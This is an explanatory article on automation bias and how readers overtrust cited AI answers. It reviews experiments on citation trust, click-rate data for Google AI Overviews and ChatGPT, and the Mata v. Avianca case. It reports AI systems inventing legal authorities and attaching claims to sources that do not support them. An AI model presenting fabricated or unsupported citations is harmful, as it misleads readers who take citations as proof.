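# Automation bias and overtrust in AI citations: why cited answers are accepted without checking the sources

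## What is automation bias, and what does a citation in an AI answer tell the reader?

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of finding and weighing information themselves. Psychologists did much of the early work on it in aviation, studying people who flew real or simulated aircraft while a computer monitored the instruments. The idea has since spread to medicine and other work in which people make decisions with advice from a machine.

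AI assistants that search the web are a recent aid of this kind. Their answers include citations, which are markers or links that tie part of the answer to a source, so a reader with doubts can open the source and check. But several experiments suggest that citations can raise trust whether or not they are sound, and that most readers don't open them.

### How a cited answer comes about

A retrieval-grounded assistant is an AI system that fetches documents for a question and writes its answer from them. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of the mechanism, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. The system retrieves documents that match the user's query, adds them to the prompt (the text that the language model receives) and instructs the model to answer from them. The full process has roughly five steps, which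 are easier to follow through a fictitious case.

A woman asks an AI assistant whether magnesium tablets help with insomnia. The system turns her question into one or more search queries. The wording matters because "magnesium insomnia benefits" and "magnesium insomnia no effect" will bring up different pages. A search engine, or a search over a private document store, then returns a list of pages, ranked by how well they match the query and by other factors. A page can match the query very well and still report weak evidence.

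Next, the system selects some of the pages and often cuts them down to passages, because long inputs cost money and models can handle only a limited amount of text. A passage about a trial's result may arrive without the paragraph about who took part. The language model then writes the answer using both the passages and what it absorbed in training, and the basic mechanism doesn't require every sentence to come from a passage. The system also adds citations. In some designs, the model writes each citation marker as it writes the sentence, and in others, a separate program matches finished sentences to passages afterwards. In both designs, the system produces the marker as well as the sentence, so a marker doesn't show that anyone has checked the sentence against the source.

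The woman gets three sentences, each with a link.

| Sentence in the answer | Cited page |
|---|---|
| Magnesium tablets help people with insomnia fall asleep faster. | A trial report in a medical journal |
| They are safe for most adults. | A national health agency's fact sheet on magnesium |
| The best time to take them is an hour before bed. | A blog post on the website of a company that sells supplements |

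It looks like a decent answer. It is short, it addresses what she asked, and one of the links goes to a health agency.

### Automation bias and its two errors

Researchers divide automation bias errors into two kinds. People make commission errors when they follow wrong advice from an automated aid without checking it against other available information, or despite that information. They make omission errors when they miss something important because the aid did not flag it.

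In the classic demonstration of automation bias, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gave the sample as 80 student volunteers in two groups. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment at greater length.

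Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. There were 100 such events over eight trials. Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and displayed what to do about them. The aid failed to announce six events, and on another six it displayed a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always accurate.

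Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six silent events, or 3%. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the same six, or about 41%. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, nearly two-thirds. Only one of them followed none of the wrong directives, while 23.1% followed all six.

The mostly reliable aid improved students' overall performance. Those who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it. But the aid also made one kind of error much more common and introduced another that was impossible without it. The same could easily be true of AI assistants. A reader may be better informed overall for using one and still pick up mistakes she would not have made alone.

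In a cited answer, a commission error means accepting a wrong sentence even though the cited page, one click away, contradicts it. An omission error is harder to spot. If some people should avoid magnesium tablets and the answer doesn't say so, a reader in that group won't notice anything wrong.

The comparison is inexact. The gauges were on the same screen as the aid, could be read at a glance and were never wrong. A trial report takes minutes to read, may be hard to understand and may itself be mistaken, so readers of cited answers seem likely to check less than the students did. But the joystick task kept the students' hands and eyes busy throughout, whereas somebody reading about magnesium at home can usually stop and check the source.

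Expertise and training offer limited protection against automation bias. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and concluded that the bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. A second experiment in Skitka's NASA report suggests that training can still reduce it. In the experiment, 144 students did a similar task, alone or in pairs. Telling them that they must verify every directive had no significant effect on either kind of error. Showing the word "Verify" beside each directive did not help either, nor did adding a second crew member. But students who were briefed about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary instructions. The briefing did not reduce omission errors. A plausible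 reason is that forewarned students could check a wrong directive, but had nothing to prompt a check when the system gave no directive.

### Trust and reliance

According to the NASA report, the students with the aid afterwards estimated that it had been about 82% reliable, both in announcing events and in giving correct directives. The true figure was 94% for each. The students still did what the aid displayed when it was wrong, even though they underestimated its reliability.

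Belief and behaviour differed here, so separate words for them are useful. Trust is how far a reader believes that the answer or the system is right. Reliance is acting on the answer or adopting it as her own. The distinction comes from research on automation. Lee and See argued in *Trust in automation* (2004) that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an aid but not use it, because she lacks the time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. She may also have little faith in a system and have to use it anyway.

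Overtrust is trusting an answer more than its reliability warrants, while overreliance is adopting an answer that is wrong. Writers often blur the two. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), for example, describes overtrust as excessive reliance. Suppose an assistant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a reader believes it is right 90% of the time. Her trust is well calibrated, which is Lee and See's term for trust that matches a system's capabilities. If she adopts all 100 answers, she still adopts ten wrong ones, which is overreliance without overtrust. Another reader may think the assistant is infallible but happen to ask only questions it gets right. He overtrusts it, but he doesn't adopt any wrong answers.

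Whether reliance is appropriate depends on the individual answer.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The reader adopts it** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **The reader rejects it** | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

A questionnaire about trust cannot show where a person belongs in this table, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice. They add that agreement with the AI is not enough either, because a person who agrees may have already known the answer. Researchers therefore often record the person's own answer before showing the advice, then record the final answer.

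In the question-answering games of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities for correct AI advice to help them. When they had started out correct, wrong advice misled them in only 1.7% of cases, though this rose above 10% when two AI models agreed on the same wrong answer. The low rates may not apply to the woman asking about magnesium, because the teams had initial answers of their own to defend and she has none.

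### Four things a reader may infer from a citation

The reader who adopts ten wrong answers along with ninety right ones has no fault in her general opinion of the assistant. She lacks a way to tell the ten from the ninety. Citations ought to supply one, and how far they do depends on what she takes them to show. There are at least four possibilities, which are easy to run together:

- **Existence:** the cited page exists.
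- **Suitability:** it is a credible enough kind of source for the question.
- **Support:** it states the claim, or the claim follows from what it states.
- **Representation:** the cited pages, taken together, fairly represent the available evidence.

A working link shows only that the source exists, but even that is useful to know. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) opens with *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in which attorneys submitted judicial authorities that an AI system had made up, and a federal court sanctioned them. Trying to look up the authorities could have exposed the problem.

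Some answers refer to evidence without linking to it. Biswas and Lin distinguish a link, which a reader can inspect, from wording that merely suggests evidence, such as "according to the agency's official notice". They examined 368,644 assistant responses that contained a checkable claim or recommendation and had received a user reply. Of these, 31.9% invoked research, experts or another outside authority, while 1.33% included a written-out web address. The gap was probably smaller for users, because the released records do not always preserve the sources that an interface displayed.

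Judging whether a source is suitable takes a little more work, though often not much. The woman can see from its web address that the blog post about bedtime belongs to a company that sells the tablets, so she can discount it without reading it. The health agency's fact sheet is a natural place to look for safety information. The trial report is harder to judge, because a medical journal is a respectable source but a single trial may be weak evidence for a general statement about what helps people with insomnia.

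To check whether the source supports the sentence in the answer, she has to open the page, find the relevant passage and compare the two. Biswas and Lin point out that a link lets readers inspect a source but does not establish that it supports the particular claim. The trial may have enrolled only people over 65, or recorded how rested they felt but not how long they took to fall asleep. In either case the sentence claims more than its source shows, even though the link works and the journal is reputable. Sadeddine and colleagues note two other problems. The assistant may generate a statement and attribute it to a real source, or it may link to a page that only cites the original. A claim can also be supported by its source and still be false. The company's blog may recommend taking the tablets an hour before bed, which would fully support the third sentence, but the advice may have no basis.

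Representation differs from the rest because it depends on how the cited pages compare with all the pages the assistant left out. The woman could read all three of her sources in full without learning anything about it. If five other trials of magnesium had found no benefit, her three links would still work, and each page could still support the sentence beside it. To find the other trials, she would have to run her own search, a step that automation bias leads people to skip, and nothing in the answer would prompt her to do so.

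## Do citations raise trust even when they are wrong?

Sources beside an answer may help a reader catch an error she would otherwise have adopted, if she opens them and compares, but she may adopt more errors than she would without them if she takes their presence as a sign that the answer is well founded and looks no further. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) described both possibilities in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* before testing them in an experiment. Three other teams have run experiments on much the same question, and the results appear to conflict. Two teams conclude that even bad citations raise trust, one found hardly any effect, and Kim and colleagues found that sources made people less likely to adopt wrong answers.

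Part of the trouble is that "wrong" can describe either the citation or the answer. A citation may be wrong even when the sentence beside it is true, for example because the link is dead or leads to a page about something else. If the answer is wrong but the citation is sound, the link is the reader's best chance of finding the error. Two of the teams altered the citations, and the other two altered the answers.

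### Random citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2024 study in which 303 people, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, were invited to ask a chatbot anything they liked. GPT-4 wrote each answer, and the researchers' site cut it to three sentences if it ran longer. Some participants got answers without citations. Others got answers with one or five citations, shown as small numerals that revealed a web address on hover.

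People in the valid group saw addresses from a Google search on the text of the answer. Nobody checked that the pages supported the answer, so "valid" means roughly "on the same subject". People in the random group saw addresses from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might link to a page about mortgages. Each person asked ten questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

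Citations raised trust. Trust averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one and 8.17 for answers with five. One citation raised trust about as much as five did, since the difference between them was well within the range of chance.

Ding and colleagues go further in their abstract, claiming that the increase "held true even when the citations were random", but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The claim seems to rest on a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. In that regression, having citations added 0.394 points to an answer's rating, and having random ones subtracted 0.268. On the usual reading of such a model, valid citations raise the rating by 0.394 points compared with no citations, and random citations raise it by only 0.126. Ding and colleagues report no test of whether 0.126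 differs from zero. The true figure may be higher, because the raw average for all cited answers, including those with random citations, was about 0.41 above the average for uncited ones, whereas the regression implies a difference of about 0.28.

The only direct comparison between random citations and none covers just the answers whose random citations people checked. These averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for uncited answers, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear 38% of the time if there were no real difference). This comparison can't settle the matter either, because it leaves out the people the claim is about, those who saw a random citation and didn't check it. The experiment therefore gives fair evidence that people trust answers with valid citations more than answers with random ones, but only a hint that they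 trust answers with random citations more than answers with none.

The analysis behind all these figures treats some 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten. Someone who rates one answer generously probably does the same with the next, so the true margins of error are probably wider than published. If they were twice as wide, the increase in trust from citations would still be statistically significant, but the decrease from random citations would not.

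Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever a participant hovered over a citation number to see the source's address. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, just under 10%. The checks were spread across 83 of the 197 people who saw citations. Among those shown five citations, 59 of 101 checked at least once, compared with 24 of 96 shown one. Curiosity may explain the difference, but a row of numbers is also easier to hover over by accident. Hovering is also a shallow check, because an address can't show whether the page supports the claim.

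Answers that people checked got lower trust ratings, which the abstract describes as "a significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations". This is a correlation, since participants chose whether to check and may have done so because they already doubted the answer. Ding and colleagues mostly interpret it that way too, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to refrain from monitoring them. Seeing the address may also have lowered some people's trust. If it did, the effect didn't last, because ratings of later answers showed no significant change after a check, even when the citation was random.

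### One bad link among good ones

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with tighter control over the text. The 4,927 participants were American adults, recruited to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone read the same nine answers, taken from an early version of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. The questions included whether gun control reduces crime, how often adults need vaccines and which jobs AI will replace. One group of 814 saw the answers without references, and another of 785 saw the same text with clickable references. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

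References raised the score by 0.091 points, or 1.5% of the scale's range, compared with 4.4% for the 0.394 points in Ding and colleagues' regression. Li and Aral also ran a demanding test that randomly reshuffled people among the groups to see how often chance alone would produce such a gap. The result was p = 0.03, so the effect is probably real, though small.

The researchers tested whether bad references raise trust as much as good ones by preparing a second version of seven of the nine answers, with one reference replaced. Five of the replacements were broken links, and two were working links to irrelevant pages. Each person in the reference group saw three of these altered answers. Trust in them was 0.021 lower, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the margin of error makes a drop much above 0.05 unlikely. People who saw a bad link in their first answer, when they were spending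 the most time, did not trust that answer or the later ones significantly less.

Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are "incorrect or hallucinated". Their experiment supports this for answers with one bad link, but they didn't test answers in which every link was bad. Readers who didn't click the one bad link had little chance of noticing the problem.

One of the answers was already wrong when Google's system produced it. Asked about government policy to fight inflation, the system recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References still significantly raised trust in this answer, though the article's title alone could have alerted a reader to the error.

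References had a significant effect on only three of the nine topics: inflation, jobs replaced by AI, and civilian oversight of the police. They had no significant effect on gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. Each topic has far fewer ratings than the full dataset, so the analysis may have missed a small gain in some of these six, although a separate test indicated that the effect does vary between topics. Firm prior opinions don't clearly explain this variation, because police oversight is also a contentious subject.

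References also seem to have prompted some activity. People who had them made 0.33 more clicks per page than people who did not, and stayed 5.9 seconds longer. That average could result from one person in ten reading a source for a minute. But the researchers counted every click on the page, including those on the rating buttons, so we cannot know how many people opened a source. Most of the extra time came in the first three answers, after which the difference shrank.

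Li and Aral also coloured the text by how certain it was. Green meant that a Google search had found similar content, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. On average, people trusted the coloured answers 0.157 points less than plain ones. The researchers conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether it signals high or low confidence. That would be strange, because it would mean that people trust a claim less when they learn that a search supports it.

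But no group saw answers with only green passages. Coloured answers had either both colours or only orange, and the orange-only ones scored 0.338 lower than the mixed ones. If about half the coloured answers were orange-only, the mixed answers would have scored about the same as plain text, so the green passages may only have offset the orange ones.

### Source icons on a screenshot

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) asked 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly to study a screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The user in the screenshot asked how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block would accelerate or what dose of labetalol to take for high blood pressure. The chatbot's answer was either right or badly wrong. One wrong answer advised watering the snake plant every day, and another gave the usual starting dose of labetalol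 as 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Beneath the answer, people saw nothing, one of three displays of the chatbot's confidence, source icons alone, or source icons with wording that suggested high or low confidence.

The type of display accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in trust. Trust was significantly higher with source icons than with one alternative, a confidence percentage, but the difference was 0.157 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect. Trust was not significantly higher with source icons than with no display. Perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the displays after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Source icons gave people a better overall impression of the chatbot than two of the confidence displays did, by up to 0.2 standard deviations.

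The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right and asked again about their trust. Trust no longer differed significantly between displays (p = 0.115), while correctness now accounted for nearly half the variation. This is only partly reassuring, because people who know an answer is wrong don't need other clues to judge it, and readers outside an experiment are seldom told.

Before the reveal, people barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, rating their accuracy at 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5 on average. Warren and colleagues had also surveyed 1,000 AI users, of whom 95.4% were at least somewhat confident in their ability to judge the accuracy of AI answers. The two samples contained different people, but both came from regular AI users on the same polling company's panel, so it is reasonable to compare them.

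The experiment used a screenshot, which limits what we can learn from it about citations. Participants could not open the sources, so the citation icons were only decorative. Each participant saw one conversation about someone else's question and had no decision to make afterwards. The researchers acknowledge these limits and suggest they may help explain why the effects were so small.

Respondents to their survey reported more checking than Ding and colleagues found in their mouse records. Nearly 95% said they verified AI answers some of the time, and reviewing the sources the AI provided was among the most common methods. Only 39 of the 1,000 respondents said they never verified anything, and 14 said they always did. The two findings are compatible, since a person who checks one answer in ten can truthfully report checking sometimes. People may also remember the times they checked better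 than the times they didn't.

Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight users, all under 30, suggest how a link can inspire confidence even if nobody opens it. One participant said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Another said she would click on a source but probably wouldn't check the information if she were in a rush. Participants disagreed about how many sources an answer needs. Some wanted as many as possible, and one suggested at least ten good ones, while others thought one credible source was enough. At least one participant still wanted links after following some to websites that didn't exist.

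### When sources reduced errors

The main contrary evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, whose August 2024 experiment required people to commit to an answer. They gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The questions were deliberately hard, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered each one correctly. For every question, participants saw a response from a fictitious AI system called Theta, which was right half the time, though they didn't know this. Responses included a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither.

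Participants could open the sources but were told not to run their own searches. The researchers took the sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found that all were real, relevant and generally accurate, though they could not check every statement. Even when Theta was wrong, the linked pages tended to contain the right information.

| What Theta's response included | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
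|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Adding sources to a bare answer cut agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and raised agreement with right ones by about six, a statistically significant difference between the two effects. Explanations, by contrast, raised agreement with Theta whether it was right or wrong.

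Despite this improvement, more than two-thirds of people still agreed with the wrong answer when they had sources that contradicted it. Real assistants also tend to explain their answers, so the last row of the table is closer to everyday use than the second. When wrong answers came with an explanation, adding sources reduced agreement from 82.8% to 76.9%. This roughly offset the increase caused by the explanation, leaving agreement almost the same as for answers with neither.

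The choice of questions may also have helped. Without sources or explanation, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the wrong answers to these questions sounded more plausible. People therefore made an unusually large number of mistakes that the sources could help them correct.

People opened at least one source in only 22% to 28% of cases, but this could still account for the whole improvement. When Theta gave a wrong answer with sources but no explanation, people opened a source 27.9% of the time, so changing somebody's mind in about a third of those cases would be enough to produce the ten-point drop. The timings fit this account. Sources added half a minute to the average time spent on a wrong answer but only 11 seconds to the time spent on a right one, perhaps because some people had found a contradiction and were trying to resolve it.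 In written comments, 45 participants mentioned disagreeing with Theta when its answer conflicted with its sources.

Sources also made people more confident, even when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources raised average confidence on those questions from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Some of this increase is probably overtrust, since most of these people had adopted a wrong answer. But people rated their confidence in their own final answer, not in Theta's. The average therefore combines people who were reassured by seeing three links with people who opened a source, spotted the error and had good reason to feel surer of their correct answer.

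In an earlier study in the same paper, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people thought aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT over video calls. On 11 occasions, someone reached the right answer after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of them the person had checked sources. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and a participant who had first accepted its answer noticed the mistake after looking at the sources. However, in four of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer.

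### Why the results differ

The four experiments gave people different things to do and different means of doing them.

| Experiment | What could be wrong | What people could inspect | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | All the citations | Web addresses | Rate their trust in answers to their own questions |
| Li and Aral | One link in some answers | Linked pages | Rate answers on public issues |
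| Warren and colleagues | The answer | Nothing beyond a screenshot | Rate a chatbot |
| Kim and colleagues | The answer | Linked pages, mostly accurate | Answer yes or no |

The studies differ first in whether they measured trust or reliance. Three of the teams asked how much people trusted an answer or a chatbot, and only Kim and colleagues recorded whether people adopted a wrong answer. In that experiment, sources made people more confident but less likely to adopt wrong answers, so the other three teams' trust scores don't measure how often citations mislead people.

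The tasks also gave people different reasons to check. Someone who must answer a yes-or-no question without knowing the answer or using a search engine has an obvious use for a link, while someone rating the trustworthiness of a paragraph on tax policy can simply give her impression. Pay does not explain the difference, because Ding and colleagues, Li and Aral, and Kim and colleagues all paid participants a fixed sum regardless of accuracy. Kim and colleagues' questions were also easy to check, since the population of Brazil appears near the top of a page, whereas one link will not settle whether gun control reduces crime.

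The quality of the sources matters just as much, because checking a source helps only if it contains something that exposes the error. The sources in Kim and colleagues' study usually did. A reader who follows a citation to a random web address can see that the citation is bad but not whether the answer is wrong, and she learns even less from a dead link.

These differences suggest that seeing sources makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer, while opening them makes people less likely to, so the overall effect depends on how many people check. Suppose that sources make people who don't open them five percentage points more likely to adopt a wrong answer, an invented figure but one consistent with the modest effects on trust. To produce the ten-point drop that Kim and colleagues saw, with 28% of people checking, sources would have to make those who did check about 49 points less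 likely to adopt it. If only 10% checked, the two effects would almost cancel out, and if fewer did, or if the sources were poor, citations would do more harm than good. If this explanation is right, the four results don't conflict, and the effect of citations in everyday use depends largely on how often people open sources outside experiments and whether a better interface can get more of them to do it.

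None of the four teams isolated the bad citations that would be hardest to catch, which link to a relevant source that doesn't quite support the claim. Ding and colleagues' random links were off the subject, Li and Aral's replacements were broken or irrelevant, and Kim and colleagues' sources were good. The woman asking about magnesium may get a link to a trial report that doesn't quite show what the answer claims, and a glance at the page would probably reassure her.

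## How often do readers and professionals open the sources?

In the one experiment where sources clearly reduced errors, people opened a source in roughly a quarter of cases. Unlike those participants, people using Google at home can look for information elsewhere, and they have less reason to check the sources. Browsing records suggest that people open the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews about 1% of the time.

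Citations can reassure people who don't open the sources and correct people who do. Under rough, partly invented assumptions, these effects almost cancel out when 10% of people check. If only 1% check, the same assumptions imply that citations raise the adoption of wrong answers by about four and a half percentage points. People at home may open sources mainly when an answer looks doubtful, which would make each click more useful, but even a very effective check can't correct many errors if almost nobody does it.

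### Clicks on Google's AI Overviews

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. About 58% of them ran at least one Google search that produced an AI Overview. They clicked a link in the Overview in 1% of visits to such pages, and an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without an Overview, people clicked a result in 15% of visits. They were also more likely to stop browsing after a page with an Overview (26% of visits, compared with 16%).

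The records included 12,593 searches with an Overview, or about 24 for each person who saw any. At a rate of 1% per visit, the average person in this group would open a cited source roughly once every four months.

The researchers had no direct record of clicks, so they checked whether the address of the next page each person visited matched a link on the search page. They repeated the searches in April to find those links, when some Overviews may have cited different pages, and collected only the first three sources from each, so they probably missed some clicks. They may also have counted a few too many, because they credited the Overview with clicks on links that also appeared in the ordinary results. The true rate could well be 2% or 3%, but for it to be 10% the researchers would have had to miss nine clicks out of ten.

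Some people may not have seen any sources to click. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a fuller analysis of the same data by Pew's own team, note that a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more". They also tested whether clicks on ordinary results dropped because Google tends to produce Overviews for longer searches and for questions, after which people might seldom click anyway. The drop remained significant after the team adjusted for these search features and for each person's habits, though they stress that their data can't establish cause.

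For an experiment described in a preliminary draft, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific in January 2026 and had them install a Chrome extension. For 374 of them, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one, so they are unlikely to have altered their behaviour to suit the researchers.

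When a search triggered an Overview, people who saw it made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside websites, while people who had it hidden made 0.61, so the Overview cut clicks by 38%. When a search triggered no Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

Agarwal and Sen counted clicks anywhere on the page, so their experiment can't show how many went to cited sources. But total clicks fell, so any clicks on citations were too few to replace those lost from ordinary results. Almost all of the drop came from searches with the Overview at the top of the page. The drop was also nearly twice as large among people who had said beforehand that they were comfortable using AI tools to find information.

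Many of the clicks lost to AI Overviews would have been made to find an answer, not to check one. Without an Overview, a woman asking about magnesium has to open a page to get much of an answer, and she may stop after one blog post. With an Overview, she reads a summary of several pages without opening any of them. She may end up better informed, but she no longer sees who wrote the page, how they worded the claim or how they qualified it, any of which might have made her doubt it.

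### Leaving the chat, or questioning the answer

People seem to leave ChatGPT for other websites even less often than they leave Google. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, used browsing records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. People visited an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to another site, while the figure for Google was 9.6%.

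The 5.4% probably understates how often people follow citations, because it includes sessions with no sources to open, such as when someone asks ChatGPT to draft an email. Shi and colleagues couldn't see what people had typed, and they counted only visits recorded as coming from ChatGPT, so they would have missed a reader who copied the title of a cited article into Google. On the other hand, one session can contain a dozen questions, any of which could have led to a visit, so the rate per answer may be lower than 5.4%.

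Readers can also question an answer without leaving the chat. In Biswas and Lin's collection of chatbot conversations, users questioned the answer ("What is your source?" or "Are you sure?") or disputed it in 28.7% of their 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation. At first sight, these users seem far more critical than those in the browsing records.

But the 28.7% is a share of replies, so it leaves out people who read an answer, believed it and closed the window without replying. The conversations also came from people who had chosen to share them, and the scrutiny was very uneven. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned or disputed about 70% of answers or more. A language model classified the replies. A human reviewer who checked samples of the replies labelled as questioning or disputing agreed with about nine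 in ten of the labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed.

Biswas and Lin's records don't show whether people clicked links, and only 1.33% of the recorded answers included a web address. By comparison, 31.9% seemed to invoke an outside authority. A small manual check suggests that about a third of these were false positives, so the true share may be closer to 21%, which would still be far larger than the share with an address. People were more likely to respond with questions and objections when an answer included an address. Links may have helped people find problems, or people who already had doubts may have asked for links.

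Asking the assistant to confirm its own claim is a weak check because the same system produces both the claim and its defence. A user learns little from a confident "yes".

### What people say they do

Survey answers suggest much more clicking than the browsing records do. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports on a nationally representative British survey by the polling company Ipsos for the Association of Online Publishers. In the survey, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's more conversational search. The Brussels Times also reports 41% for search without AI, though it attributes the 34% to Google's "AI-assisted search mode".

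Reeves argues for publishers, who lose visitors when people stop clicking and so have a reason to present the figures as alarmingly low. Yet even these figures are well above the 1% from Pew Research Center. People probably overstate how much they click, because a question about links draws attention to them and stating an intention to click takes less effort than clicking.

However, the survey figures may be less inflated than they look. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 28% of searches with an Overview led to at least one click on an outside website, and this rose to 46% when the extension hid the Overview. The British respondents' 34% and 41% are close to these rates if they had the whole results page in mind, but 34% is far too high if they meant the links inside the Overview. Pew Research Center's figure for the whole page is much lower, at about 9%, perhaps partly because Pew counted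 only the next page that people visited, while Agarwal and Sen excluded people who rarely browse.

The ChatGPT figures alone also can't show that people exaggerate. Although 26% of people said they would click and only 5.4% of sessions included a visit, the two figures would match if only about a fifth of sessions had involved a web search and all the visits came from those sessions.

Willingness to click on sources seems to vary with age. About a fifth of respondents aged 25 to 35 said they would definitely need to click on a media link, compared with 15% of those aged 18 to 24 and 8% of those aged 55 or over. Agarwal and Sen found that Overviews reduced clicking more among participants over 37 than among younger ones, which is consistent with the low figure for older respondents.

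Frequent users also seem more likely to stop at the AI answer. Almost 40% of daily AI Mode users finished their search inside it, compared with around a quarter of people who used it about once a month. Reeves takes this as evidence that habitual use makes people complacent. Habitual use may have that effect, but people who are satisfied with AI answers also have more reason to use AI Mode every day.

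### Why a click is not a check

Most of the disagreement between these figures disappears once it is clear what each is a share of.

| Source | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 1% opened a cited source | Visits to Google pages with an AI Overview |
| Agarwal and Sen | 28% led to an outside website | Searches with an AI Overview, counting links anywhere on the page |
| Shi and colleagues | 5.4% led to an outside website | ChatGPT sessions, with or without a web search |
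| Biswas and Lin | 28.7% questioned or disputed the answer | Replies to checkable chatbot answers |
| Reeves | 26% said they would click a media link | ChatGPT users in a survey |

None of these figures measures how often people check sources. The Brussels Times describes the 26% as people who click on links "to verify the information", but Reeves mentions only whether they would click. People open links for many other reasons. Shi and colleagues found that reference works, online tools, academic sites and sites for software developers made up a larger share of visits from ChatGPT than of visits from Google. Someone who opens an online tool probably wants to use it, and a reader of a reference work may just want to learn more.

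The woman asking about magnesium might click on the supplement company's blog because she has decided to buy the tablets, not to check the answer. She might also open the trial report, see a medical journal's name at the top and close it. She would then know that the source exists and is respectable, but she wouldn't have checked the claim itself. Both visits look the same in browsing records as one in which she compared the report with the answer.

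She could also check without clicking, by running a second search, going straight to the health agency's website or asking a pharmacist. Pew Research Center would have recorded the second search as "continuing to search Google". People can't compare an Overview with the sources it cites without opening one, so the 1% is close to an upper limit on how often they do that. They could check in other ways more often.

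Readers who don't click on a source don't always believe the answer. In the Ipsos survey, about a third of people felt no need to click when they completely trusted the source, and about a third when they completely distrusted it. Some of those who distrusted the source may have dismissed the answer.

It would also help to know how clicking varies with the stakes. Readers have little reason to check a source for an actor's age, so a 1% average across all searches could hide a much higher rate for medical questions.

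### Lawyers who cited cases that did not exist

Professionals sometimes accept AI citations without checking them, even though many have a duty to check and face penalties if they don't. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a court sanctioned attorneys for citing made-up authorities. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions, the attorneys were resisting an airline's attempt to have a personal injury claim dismissed. They used ChatGPT for research because, they explained, their subscription to a legal database gave them limited access to federal cases. They then filed a document that cited at least six decisions that did not exist.

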